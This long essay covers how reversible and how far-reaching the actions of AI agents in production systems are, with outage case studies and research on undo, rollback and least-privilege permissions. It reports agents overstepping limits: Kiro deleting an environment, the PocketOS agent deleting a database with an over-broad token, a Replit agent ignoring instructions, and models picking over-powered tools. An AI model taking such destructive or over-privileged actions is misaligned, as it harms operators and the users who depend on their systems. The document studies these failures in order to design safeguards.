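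Large releases are harder to repair than small ones. If a release contains 40 changes and one breaks something, the team has to find the faulty change, and rolling back the release also removes the 39 good ones. Releasing one change at a time avoids both problems. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, lists small batches and strong version control among the lessons of DORA's 2025 survey because they protect against instability when AI makes it tempting to commit huge blocks of code. This suggests limiting how much an agent can put in one pull request, which is much easier to enforce than a rule about good judgment.

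For its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed people between 13 June and 21 July 2025. The sample was nearly 5,000 technology professionals, and DORA also collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). DORA estimated that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who used AI more would report greater effectiveness but also less stable software delivery.

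In 2024, DORA linked AI adoption to slower and less stable delivery. In 2025, it linked adoption to faster delivery, but still to less stability (RedMonk, 2025). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

The finding is weaker evidence about agents than it looks. Respondents judged both their own use of AI and the stability of their own software, and the analysis compared similar people rather than assigning AI to some of them at random. Mid-2025 was also early for agents that work unattended. According to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026), DORA announced in September 2026 that it would not run a survey that year, so it won't be able to repeat the measurement soon.

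Newer data come from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing and analyzed more than 22 million workflows on its own systems from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that builds of the main copy of the code now succeed more often, after a five-year low, and that developers repair broken ones sooner. This is encouraging, but a successful build shows only that the code passed its tests, not that it caused fewer outages.

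Meanwhile, the number of changes keeps growing. AI more than doubled the number of changes that Spotify's developers merge each month. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company reviewed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity as a result. It had to because a team that makes twice as many changes, with the same proportion failing, has twice as many failures. To stay within the same 43-minute error budget, the team has to halve either the failure rate or the harm from each failure.

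### When automation repeats a mistake

Google's automation once wiped several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, more than a person typing commands could have destroyed. The data was in a cluster for Bigtable, Google's storage system for very large tables, on machines with 12 disks each. Engineers had left the first disk of each machine unused to make the cluster faster. A year later, another piece of automation checked that first disk to decide whether each machine was free, so it treated them all as empty and wiped them.

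Google could recover because it had several live copies of the data. It concluded that people should be careful about letting automation rely on implicit signs that something is safe. An unused first disk had been a good sign that a machine was empty until somebody left the disk unused for another reason and nobody updated the program.

The same book describes a second case in a sidebar called *Automation: Enabling Failure at Scale*. When Google retires a rack of machines, software erases the disks. One such process failed after it had erased the disks, and engineers restarted it from the beginning. The software correctly found no machines left to erase and passed on an empty list. The next program treated an empty list as "everything", and within minutes it had wiped nearly all the machines that Google kept in other companies' data centers. Users noticed little because Google's own data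 centers took over the traffic, but reinstalling the machines took most of two days. Google then added more sanity checks and limited how fast the process could erase machines.

The rate limit would have helped even if nobody had foreseen the empty list, because it doesn't depend on knowing what will go wrong. Similarly, a limit of, say, one deleted resource per hour would restrain an agent whatever its reasoning.

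Google had also learned to restrict permissions. Its early scripts needed full administrator rights on many machines to do almost anything. Google replaced this access with small programs that each performed particular operations and recorded who had requested them. Changes to these programs required a code review. Permission to install software on a machine no longer included permission to read the logs stored there. The PocketOS token was created to manage web domains but could also delete databases, and Google had spent years getting rid of credentials with such broad permissions.

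When automation works well, the people who used to do the work lose practice. If the automation then fails, they may not know how to take over, or the manual procedure may no longer exist. The SRE book recommends regular drills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues now argue that trying to preserve manual skills that don't scale is counterproductive, and that engineers should focus on designing limits for the agents. That may be right for Google, which has the resources for several layers of automated protection, but a small company whose only fallback is an engineer who knows the database should probably keep the drills.

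### A script follows a procedure, but an agent may choose one

All of this experience comes from software that does the same thing each time. Google says that automation is most valuable for consistency in "well-scoped, known procedures", and a standard change is one. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) explains that an agent, unlike a script, may choose different tools, use them in a different order or revise its plan along the way, because its next step isn't determined by fixed branches in a program.

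Approving a task in advance therefore doesn't approve every way of doing it. Restarting Cost Explorer could have been a routine repair, but Kiro chose to delete the environment. Grigorev asked his agent to remove duplicates, and it proposed destroying everything in the state file. Under ITIL, a new procedure would have needed a new assessment, but an agent can invent a procedure in the middle of the job, and the original approval still appears to cover it.

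A good track record is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a script. If a script has replaced 500 certificates without trouble, its next run will follow the same steps, and the main danger is that the environment it runs in has changed, as in the Bigtable case. An agent that has done the job 500 times may do it differently the next time because of an unfamiliar error message. Its errors are also harder to fix, since an agent may repeat a mistake after being told not to, whereas a bug fixed in a script stays fixed.

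Agents do have an advantage over scripts in that they can investigate. The Bigtable automation couldn't find out why the first disk was unused. An agent could have looked at the other 11 disks and found them full of data, or read the old configuration notes. But it might just as easily have guessed, as the PocketOS agent did when it assumed that its deletion would affect only staging. Being able to investigate makes agents useful for work that no script can handle, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a pre-approved change needs.

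One solution is to approve actions in advance instead of tasks. Sharma and Shah suggest treating each of the model's decisions as a proposal, which ordinary software with fixed rules permits or refuses. Google has a similar system. Its agents can't run raw scripts on production systems and must choose from a list of available operations. Before Actus carries out an operation, it does a trial run that changes nothing, checks that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions in progress. The agent still chooses which operation to request, but each operation is again a known procedure.

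Even a known procedure isn't always safe. Moving traffic away from a group of machines is usually low-risk, but it can overload the remaining machines when a region is busiest. Actus therefore has to check the spare capacity at the moment of the request. An organization without such a system can start with a short list of permitted commands. It should assess each addition as carefully as it would assess a new standard change under ITIL, because an agent may use the command in any task.

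## When can an action really be undone?

Before a command goes on the list of things an agent may do, someone should find out what it would take to reverse it. There are four questions to ask about any action:

1. Does the undo restore the earlier state completely?
2. How long does it take?
3. What does it cost in money, labor and lost work?
4. How long does the chance to undo the action last?

Grigorev couldn't have answered the fourth question before he lost his course platform, because he didn't know that the snapshot AWS later restored existed.

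People easily forget the fourth question when the undo is simple. Microsoft gives the example of a variable group, a set of shared values that a production pipeline reads when it runs. Restoring an old value is easy, but Microsoft calls the change "reversible in theory but risky in practice", because the error may have an impact only seconds after someone notices it. Correcting the value doesn't recall software that the pipeline has already released with the wrong one.

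In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the state before it, however long that takes and however much it costs. *POLAR* (2026) starts from this definition but gives each action that an agent proposes a graded reversibility score. Before an action runs, *POLAR* also shows the cost and side effects of reversing it.

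### Four kinds of undo

| Class | What the undo does | Example | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | Puts the earlier state back with nothing lost | Reverting an edit on an unmerged branch | Somebody builds on the edit first |
| Restorable from a copy | Loads a saved version | Recovering a table from last night's backup | The copy is old, incomplete or gone |
| Compensable | Offsets the action with a new one | Refunding a payment, or sending a corrected email | Someone has already acted on the original |
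| Irreversible | Nothing | Leaking a secret, or deleting data along with its backups | Not applicable |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the details. A follow-up email can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo sending the salary list to the whole company. The owner of a leaked password can change it to stop further use, but can't take back what a stranger has already read with it.

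*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever is acting can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper adds a class of actions that are hard to recover from because undoing them requires a person or an outside process. The PocketOS deletion belongs in this class, since only the hosting company could reverse it.

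Few tools that change anything seem to meet all three conditions. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They judged that 333 of these have no outside effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. (Anthropic's much lower estimate, that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, counts the calls agents made and not the tools on offer.)

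The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and the 31 may be too many. Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving an AI's suggested ratings, and rated only two tools in the whole sample exactly restorable. This suggests that people should distrust a first impression that something is easy to undo, though one person's AI-assisted review doesn't settle which labels are right.

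### How a supposed undo fails

A backup helps only if it survives the mistake. If a company keeps its nightly backups in the same cloud account as the database, a credential that can delete the database can often delete the backups too. Keeping a copy under a separate account that no agent's credential can reach prevents this.

Even a backup that survives may not work. The file may be incomplete, or the only person who knew the decryption key may have left. The backup may also load correctly but take nine hours, which nobody will know until they try it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for using AI in software security, lets an agent disconnect a production machine from the network without human approval only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested.

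Database migrations, which change the structure of a database, can destroy data that reversing them doesn't bring back. Suppose an agent removes a column of delivery notes because the new version of a shop's program no longer uses it. The new version turns out to be faulty, so the team goes back to the old one, which needs the column and fails on the next order. The developers can run a reverse migration, but this only creates an empty column with the old name. They have to restore the notes from a backup, so a rollback that should have taken a minute may take the rest of the day.

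Restoring a copy also erases whatever people have done since it was saved. If a shop takes 200 orders an hour and notices a fault after three hours, restoring the snapshot from just before the fault removes 600 orders too. Waghmare and Sufi showed this in a small test with text files. An agent edited a file, somebody else edited another paragraph, and the test program then undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved file. This erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares both edits with the original, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped so that a person could decide.

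The same thing happened with a database. An agent created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the row. A test that only compares the restored state with the original would have passed, so it should also check that later work is still there.

Sources disagree about whether sending a message can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a public-sector agent that emails incoming documents to the responsible department, and rate this action as reversible because the human recipients can correct mistakes. Both views are reasonable, since a colleague can forward a misdirected document to the right department, but a stranger who has read someone's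 medical file will still know what it says. A rule for agents should therefore distinguish emails by recipient and content.

An agent may also not know whether there is anything to undo. If it asks a payment service to charge a customer and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the charge may or may not have gone through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such lost replies in 12 workflows. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs under normal conditions. On tasks they could normally do, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time. When agents simply tried again, they duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

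The main tests used two small models, though the gap also appeared in commercial ones. Better models may narrow it, but the service has to provide part of the fix. An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. These keys raised the rate of successful recovery in the subscription-renewal task from 40% to 100%. Only three of the 12 services supported them, and a key has no effect if the service ignores it.

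The undo features in agent products can also fail to restore everything. Hapuarachchi's *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery features on real work, of which 19 described a full recovery. Rollback worked fully in one of the 15 reports that involved it. When a user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit, they also lost their own uncommitted changes. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

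Most of the reports are bug reports, so these figures aren't failure rates, but they are useful for comparing features. Logs of the agent's actions had the best results, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because a person could read the logs and work out the repair. A team that can't yet trust its undo feature should at least keep a complete log.

### When a rollback removes the fixes too

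Most software teams treat going back to the previous version as the safest way to undo a change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that this becomes risky when changes arrive quickly, a difficulty they call the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". A hypothetical morning at an online shop illustrates it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The shop runs a version with no serious new faults |
| 10:20 | Change A adds a discount feature, which by mistake applies some discounts twice |
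| 10:40 | Change B closes a security hole that let customers read each other's orders |
| 11:00 | Change C corrects the sales tax on invoices |
| 11:20 | Somebody notices the double discounts |

Going back to the 10:00 version stops the double discounts, but it also reopens the security hole and brings back the wrong tax. Removing only change A would be better if nothing else relies on it. If change C calculates tax with code that A introduced, removing A breaks the invoices.

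A rollback at 10:30 would have undone change A almost perfectly. After that, the change became harder to undo, even though nobody touched it, because colleagues kept adding work on top of it. Releasing one change at a time makes the faulty one easier to find, but the team still has to notice the fault before the next release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe organizations that aim to produce up to four times as much code with AI. At four times the output, the shop would merge a change every five minutes instead of every 20, and by 11:20 there would be 11 later changes on top of A instead of two.

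Waghmare and Sufi found a small example of the problem in Git. In their test, they undid an agent's change by going back one version. When a colleague had added a change in the meantime, this removed the colleague's change from the branch's latest version and left the agent's in place. A simple check that the latest version was still the agent's prevented this.

Google recommends two alternatives to a full rollback. One is a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. If change A had one, the shop could have disabled discounts within seconds and kept B and C. The other is to "fix forward", which means releasing a small repair on top of the existing changes. Google wants AI to write such repairs automatically.

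Turning off a feature flag is a much better way to undo a release than fixing forward, because it returns customers to behavior the team has already seen working. A repair written during an incident is new code and can introduce new bugs. Fixing forward may be the only choice when 11 other changes block a rollback, but an organization shouldn't call a change reversible just because an agent could probably write a patch for it. Requiring a flag on each feature is a sensible condition for letting agents release features by themselves.

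### Approval doesn't make an action reversible

Safin and Balta argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on how the tool works and what a rollback requires in practice, not on who authorizes the action. Requiring approval may prevent some wrong deletions, but once a database with no backup is deleted, the data is lost whether a manager approved the deletion or the agent acted alone.

Organizations can avoid misleading risk ratings by rating each action as if nobody were going to check it. For example, a team might rate "delete customer account" as low-risk because a senior engineer always signs it off. If the team later removes the sign-off to save time, the low rating remains in the records and seems to justify letting the agent delete accounts alone.

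Whether an action can be undone depends partly on who has to undo it. A hosting provider may be able to restore a volume that its customer can't, and an administrator may be able to restore a permission that an agent has removed from itself. Waghmare and Sufi's second condition covers this because it concerns what the acting party can restore without help. Some actions are therefore reversible only with another party's help, and an organization should treat them as irreversible unless it has an agreement with that party.

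### Is reversibility the most important criterion?

Ghanem calls reversibility "the single most important criterion" for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". He points to Replit, where the agent ignored its instructions and a recovery limited the damage. Reversibility also matters because agents make many mistakes that nobody predicted. A good undo works on those too, while a test catches only the faults its author thought of.

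Reverting a change doesn't undo the harm it caused while it was in place. Suppose an agent at a company that routes emergency calls changes a firewall rule, and the new rule blocks incoming calls. Twelve minutes later, an engineer restores the old rule with one command. No data is missing, but someone who had a heart attack during those 12 minutes may have died.

The harm from a mistake is roughly the harm done per minute, multiplied by the minutes until someone notices and finishes undoing it, plus any lasting damage. A good undo shortens the time and reduces the lasting damage, but it doesn't change the harm per minute, which is trivial if the mistake affects a company's lunch menu and enormous if it affects emergency calls.

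"Reversible" is more useful as a description of whether a system can be returned to its earlier state. The firewall change was reversible in this sense, even though nobody can reverse a death. A defender of Ghanem could save his claim by counting the death as part of the change, but "reversible" would then mean "does no lasting harm", and the criterion would include severity, which Ghanem lists separately as consequence. With the narrower meaning, his claim works well for most engineering, where a few bad minutes do little harm, and badly where minutes matter. Ghanem says that his framework would need a separate treatment of consequence for systems that control physical equipment.

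The other frameworks don't rely on a technical undo either. Waghmare and Sufi say reversibility doesn't replace severity, and they class changes to access and availability as hard to recover from. Microsoft lists changes to network security rules among the low-reversibility actions that agents should never perform autonomously, even though someone can usually restore the old rule.

### Building the undo in advance

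Reversibility depends on tools, so engineers can change it. A task that is too dangerous for an agent this month may be suitable next month if someone builds a way to undo it, even with the same model.

**Delayed deletion** is probably the simplest measure. The system hides the data at once but keeps it for a fixed period, as Railway now does for 48 hours. The period has to be longer than people take to notice the data is missing. With a 48-hour delay, a table deleted on Friday evening is permanently gone by Sunday evening, which is too soon if nobody needs it until Monday. For a table that only the monthly accounts use, the delay should be well over a month. Keeping the data takes extra storage, and the company may have to make exceptions for personal data that the law requires it to erase promptly.

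**Snapshots before each run** make many edits reversible. Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm, before the agent acts, that it has saved the earlier state. In their tests, the edit didn't go ahead when saving failed. But a snapshot can restore only what it contains. When they replayed 1,209 harmless runs from two collections of agent tests, saving files in advance reduced requests for human approval only from 1,904 to 1,903. Much of that work was customer service, so the reduction should be larger for coding agents, which mainly edit files. Snapshots still won't help with payments, emails or permissions.

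**Blocks that expire by themselves** end without anyone having to notice a mistake. Ghanem's example is an agent that blocks a suspicious network address for a limited time. Suppose the limit is 15 minutes and the address belongs to a large customer's office. The customer loses service for 15 minutes, even if no engineer is available to lift the block. Temporary permissions and test machines can be set to expire in the same way. An expiry time limits only how long the harm lasts, so it wouldn't have been enough for the emergency calls.

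**Two-step schema changes** solve the problem of the dropped column. The team first adds what the new program needs and leaves the old column in place. For a while, the program writes to both the old and new structures, so the team can go back to the previous version without losing data. Someone removes the old column only after the new version has proved reliable. An agent can do nearly all of this work alone, but a person decides on the removal, perhaps weeks later and with a fresh backup.

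**Drafts** do something similar for official records. In what Safin and Balta call "write staging," the agent writes to a provisional record, and the real one changes only when someone confirms it. Until then, undoing a mistake only requires discarding the draft.

**Copies of databases** let an agent make mistakes without changing the real data. Some database systems can create a branch, a separate copy that shares all unchanged data with the original and so takes up little extra space. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent adding loyalty tiers for customers. The agent adds the new column in one branch and fills it in on a second. When it finds that almost every customer has landed in the lowest tier, it discards the second branch and tries again with different thresholds. The real database changes only after the tests pass.

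Agents use such copies heavily. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Current systems are not ready for very large numbers of branches. In a benchmark, Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times as long as its competitor Dolt to create a branch, while reads in Dolt became five to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. These delays hardly matter to a team that needs three branches a day. A bigger difficulty is that the benchmark assumes nobody else is using the database. In production, customers keep writing to the original while the agent works on its copy, so merging the two raises the problem of later writes again.

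### Agents that work in transactions

Databases have long grouped several steps into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Researchers are now trying to let agents do the same for work that extends beyond a single database.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse. The system measures severity as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. It calculates this score before and after each repair attempt, which can use at most 20 commands. The repair stays unless the score has risen, in which case the undo agent reverses the commands one by one, starting with the last.

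This only works if every command can be undone, so STRATUS rejects irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves it to a backup volume instead.

STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in a benchmark when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing, and two when the researchers allowed it only one attempt. Besides limiting damage, undoing made the agent far better at the job, because each new attempt started from the original fault without the problems the agent had added. The sample is small and the model, GPT-4o, is old, but the comparison used the same model throughout. On another benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but the researchers concede that in eight of the nine it exploited the fact that the artificial faults disappeared after a restart.

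The guarantee has limits. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent stops every copy of a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. The severity score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Other agents see only the scores before and after, but customers would have had no service in between. The score also has no term for lost data, so a command that corrupted records without setting off an alert would pass. The method also lets only one agent make changes at a time.

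Other systems delay actions they can't reverse. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent's local changes on a shadow copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both. This can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent reading a log that contains a password, summarizing it and posting the summary to a chat channel. In 45 tasks with such risks, Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while defenses modelled on existing products stopped 14. Rolling back took about four milliseconds, although the researchers tested only five rollback sequences.

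*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delay with compensation. An agent booking a trip makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, though sometimes for a fee. It holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix blocked all 500 that it should have blocked and sent the other 500. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail, Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly, while most alternatives completed 7% or less. A simpler method that replayed work from saved checkpoints did almost as well, at 53%, but it can't hold back an email.

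All of this depends on someone having classified each tool correctly, and systems differ in what they do when nobody has. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and, after a failure, runs a matching action to offset each one. If it can't find a matching action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. A tool that emails customers would then count as harmless because nobody had registered a way to compensate for it. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which will cause some needless interruptions but is a much safer default for a live system.

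Hapuarachchi found no public report of any of these research guarantees in use in real operations, and none of the 26 coding agents in the study could compensate for changes it had already made in outside systems. For now, a team that wants such protection has to build it around its own tools. A good first step is an outbox that holds an agent's emails until the agent finishes its task, because it is fairly easy to write and emails can't be undone once they are sent.

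## How far can one mistake spread?

The harm a mistake does per minute depends on how many systems, users or records it reaches, and a ticket lists only those that someone meant to change. In February 2026, Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, released a small program to automate the routine job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. The program requested a list of the blocks awaiting deletion but left the filter's value blank, so the server returned every block (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). By the time an engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, and many services that used them were unreachable.

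This task was meant to affect only the blocks awaiting deletion, but its possible reach was all 4,306 because the program could delete any of them. Cloudflare's account mentions no AI agent, but an agent could easily write or run the same faulty request. Organizations should rank tasks by their possible reach, because their intended reach holds only when the work goes right. Possible reach depends on the scope of permissions, which other systems rely on the changed part, and how fast the change spreads.

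### One agent with two credentials

Suppose an agent has to find out why last night's release of an invoice service failed. Its credential lets it read that service's settings, logs and health reports, but not change anything. If the agent misreads the logs, a developer may waste an hour on the wrong explanation.

Now suppose the same agent gets the same ticket with the engineer's own credential, which can change every service in production. The agent is just as likely to misread the logs, but it might now delete a working system while trying to "clean up" the failed release. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that "authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." The task therefore belongs near the top of the list if the agent has the read-only credential, but near the bottom if it has the engineer's.

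Capable agents may use extra permissions even when a task doesn't need them. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten leading models choose from a list of 20 skills, which are packaged sets of instructions, each for one kind of work. The models failed to pick a suitably narrow skill for 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, mostly because they picked one with more power than the request needed. Nobody was trying to trick them, but the researchers deliberately made the broader skills convenient and didn't tell the models to prefer narrow ones, so failures may be rarer in ordinary work.

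Agents also tend to turn to more powerful tools when something fails. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 544 tasks with six tools each. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. Three of the tools did this through the normal personnel system, while the other three had far more power than necessary, such as one that wrote directly to the employee database. Each ordinary tool returned a temporary error on the first attempt but would have worked on the second.

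Labelling the tools by their level of power reduced premature use of the powerful ones by up to 19.3 percentage points. In the best case, labels combined with an instruction to prefer the least power raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even with this gain, a team that wants to be sure the agent won't use a powerful tool has to withhold it.

Read and write permissions deserve separate decisions, since an agent can often have wide permission to read and very narrow permission to change things. Jarmak cites one company where agents with too little access reasoned from incomplete information, while agents with too much turned small mistakes into large ones. Research on operations agents also supports starting with reading. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found fairly strong evidence for agents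 that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations.

### Systems that rely on the changed part

On 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's automation left one DNS record empty. DNS translates names into network addresses, and this record held the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS restored the record in under three hours, but its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes failures that lasted much longer.

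The system that launches new virtual servers relied on DynamoDB and didn't fully recover until the following afternoon. Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, then began removing healthy machines because new ones had started before their network settings arrived. Callers to businesses that ran their call centers on AWS got busy tones.

Because of a defect, Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, looked up certain users through a service in Northern Virginia even when the customer's data was elsewhere. Few people can have known about this dependency. For about an hour and a half, those users couldn't run queries in any region. Someone estimating the reach of a change should therefore check which systems actually contact the changed part, since the architecture diagram may be wrong.

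The damage also depends on how each system responds when something it relies on fails. In November 2025, a bad data file for Cloudflare's bot detector disrupted traffic across its network for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare concedes in *Code Orange* (2025) that the network could have let visitors through with less accurate bot detection. According to the completion report for *Code Orange*, a system that can't read a new configuration now keeps using the old one.

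### Changes that arrive everywhere at once

The November file spread so widely because Cloudflare sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds, although it released new software gradually. By the time an engineer notices a fault one minute after such a change, it has already reached every server. In December 2025, another configuration change broke 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

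Releasing code gradually doesn't help if the trigger for a fault spreads by another route. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on its June 2025 outage, which involved new code for checking customers' usage limits. Google had released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. Anyone rating an agent's permission to edit such policies should consider how fast the edits spread, even if the agent can't change the code.

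### Estimating reach before the work starts

Schulman and Perot (2018) describe how Google's engineers list the ordinary automated workflows that affect production, such as machine upgrades and configuration changes for a whole data center, and work out the blast radius of each. With an agent, it makes sense to start from what its credential allows, because the agent may take an action outside the listed workflows.

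The list of permissions should include indirect ones. An agent that can't delete a backup may still be able to edit the policy that forbids it, take on an administrator's role, or ask another service to do the deletion. Jarmak recommends testing the limits by trying a forbidden change with the agent's credential and checking that the system refuses it. The test is safest on a disposable resource, in case the change goes through.

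The team then finds out which systems rely on what the agent can change, and counts the users and records involved. Exact numbers are often easy to get. For example, a query can count the rows that match a condition before anyone deletes them. If the team expected three rows and the query finds 300,000, that is a clear reason to stop.

The team should also ask whether the action touches something that many systems share. Four kinds of shared component deserve particular suspicion:

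- **Identity systems** decide who can sign in, so a fault can lock out the people who need to repair it.
- **DNS** tells other systems where to find a service, which may be running perfectly but be unreachable.
- **Build pipelines** can put the same fault into every program that passes through them.
- **Global configuration** can change the behavior of every server at once.

Systems that are otherwise separate can fail together if they update on the same schedule. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how the monitoring company Datadog ran on three cloud providers, which should have protected it from a failure at any one of them. In 2023, its machines all installed an operating system update in the same period, and the resulting outage cost $5 million.

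The length of an edit gives little indication of any of this. The table shows four changes at an imaginary company.

| Change | Lines edited | Who has a problem if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the user manual | 2,000 | Readers who follow a wrong instruction |
| Renaming parts of an internal reporting tool | 300 | The 12 employees who use the tool |
| Adding tax to prices that already include it | 1 | All 40,000 customers who get an invoice that month |
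| Changing the DNS record for the login page | 1 | Everyone who tries to sign in |

Limiting the size of an agent's edits makes review easier, but it wouldn't prevent the double tax. Documentation can also cause harm, and a page that agents consult, like Amazon's outdated wiki, has a wider reach than one that only a few people read.

### The same action at a different hour

An action's reach can change with the load, so Google's Actus checks spare capacity before it takes a cell (a group of machines that serves traffic) out of the load balancer. Suppose a region has five equal cells. At night each runs at 60% of its capacity, so if an agent removes one, the other four rise to 75% and users notice nothing. At the evening peak each runs at 90%, and removing one would push the others to 112.5%, which they can't handle. A cell that fails under the load would send even more traffic to the rest,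 so the same command would affect everyone in the region.

Removing one of *n* equal cells is safe only if each is using no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. The limit is 80% for five cells and 50% for two, though a team would set it lower to allow for sudden increases in traffic. A policy can let an agent remove a cell without approval below the limit and require approval above it, as long as software checks the load at the moment of the request. If nobody can build that check, the team should rate the action as if it always happened at the busiest hour.

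### What each limit stops and misses

Each of these methods stops a different kind of error. Most apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them.

Agents should have their own identities. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn against letting agents use their developers' standing credentials, since a single bad prompt could then bring down global infrastructure. A separate identity stops an agent from inheriting all its user's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did before the Cost Explorer interruption. It doesn't prevent errors within the agent's own permissions, and it gives little protection if someone leaves a more powerful token where the agent can find it, as happened at PocketOS.

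Granting an agent permissions only as a task requires them limits the reach of a mistake to that task. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an agent fixing a failing test, which shouldn't also get permission to change the pipeline. Companies have traditionally given people permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), software can set an agent's permissions for each task because the tasks arrive as text.

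An agent with on-demand permission to delete servers can still delete the wrong one, so the permission should name the server. For a rollback, Jarmak describes a token that covers one service and one operation and expires after use. The software that sets permissions may also grant more or less than the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends counting the legitimate requests that such software refuses as well as the attacks it prevents. That is sensible because engineers who keep running into refusals will probably ask for broader permissions.

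Separate environments keep an agent that is meant to work in staging from accidentally damaging production, provided that no credential it can reach works in both. They don't keep a faulty change that passes its staging tests from reaching production. Cloudflare's staging system closely resembled production, but its test data didn't reveal that the clean-up program would delete everything. Dividing production can limit the damage from such faults. Cloudflare now runs separate copies of one of its services for different groups of customers, so a fault in the copy for free customers needn't affect paying ones.

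Rate limits reduce the damage from errors that repeat. Cloudflare's program withdrew 1,100 address blocks, about 22 a minute, before the engineer stopped it. Limited to one a minute, it would have withdrawn about 50. But a rate limit doesn't stop a single large action, such as the PocketOS deletion.

A circuit breaker stops the work automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. Cloudflare plans one that would halt changes that are too fast or too broad, and possibly those that coincide with trouble in customers' services. It would stop a runaway program even if no engineer were watching, but it can't reverse deletions made before it trips, and it won't react to damage that nobody measures. A breaker with faulty measurements can also do harm. In the AWS outage, unreliable health checks triggered automatic protection that took working load balancer capacity out of service until engineers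 turned the protection off. AWS is now limiting how much capacity that protection can remove.

A dry run shows what a command would do before it changes anything. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every production system that agents use to support dry runs. A dry run of Cloudflare's clean-up would have listed all 4,306 blocks, and a simple rule could have rejected any list with far more entries than there were customer requests. Without such a rule, someone has to read the output and notice that it is wrong.

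A dry run usually shows only the direct effect of a change. For a DNS change, it might show the one altered record but not the services that would fail. Its result can also go out of date before the real run. The AWS outage began in a similar way, when a program checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then took so long to apply it that the check was no longer valid. The system should therefore repeat important checks right before it acts, and reject the request if anything relevant has changed.

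### When strangers can influence the agent

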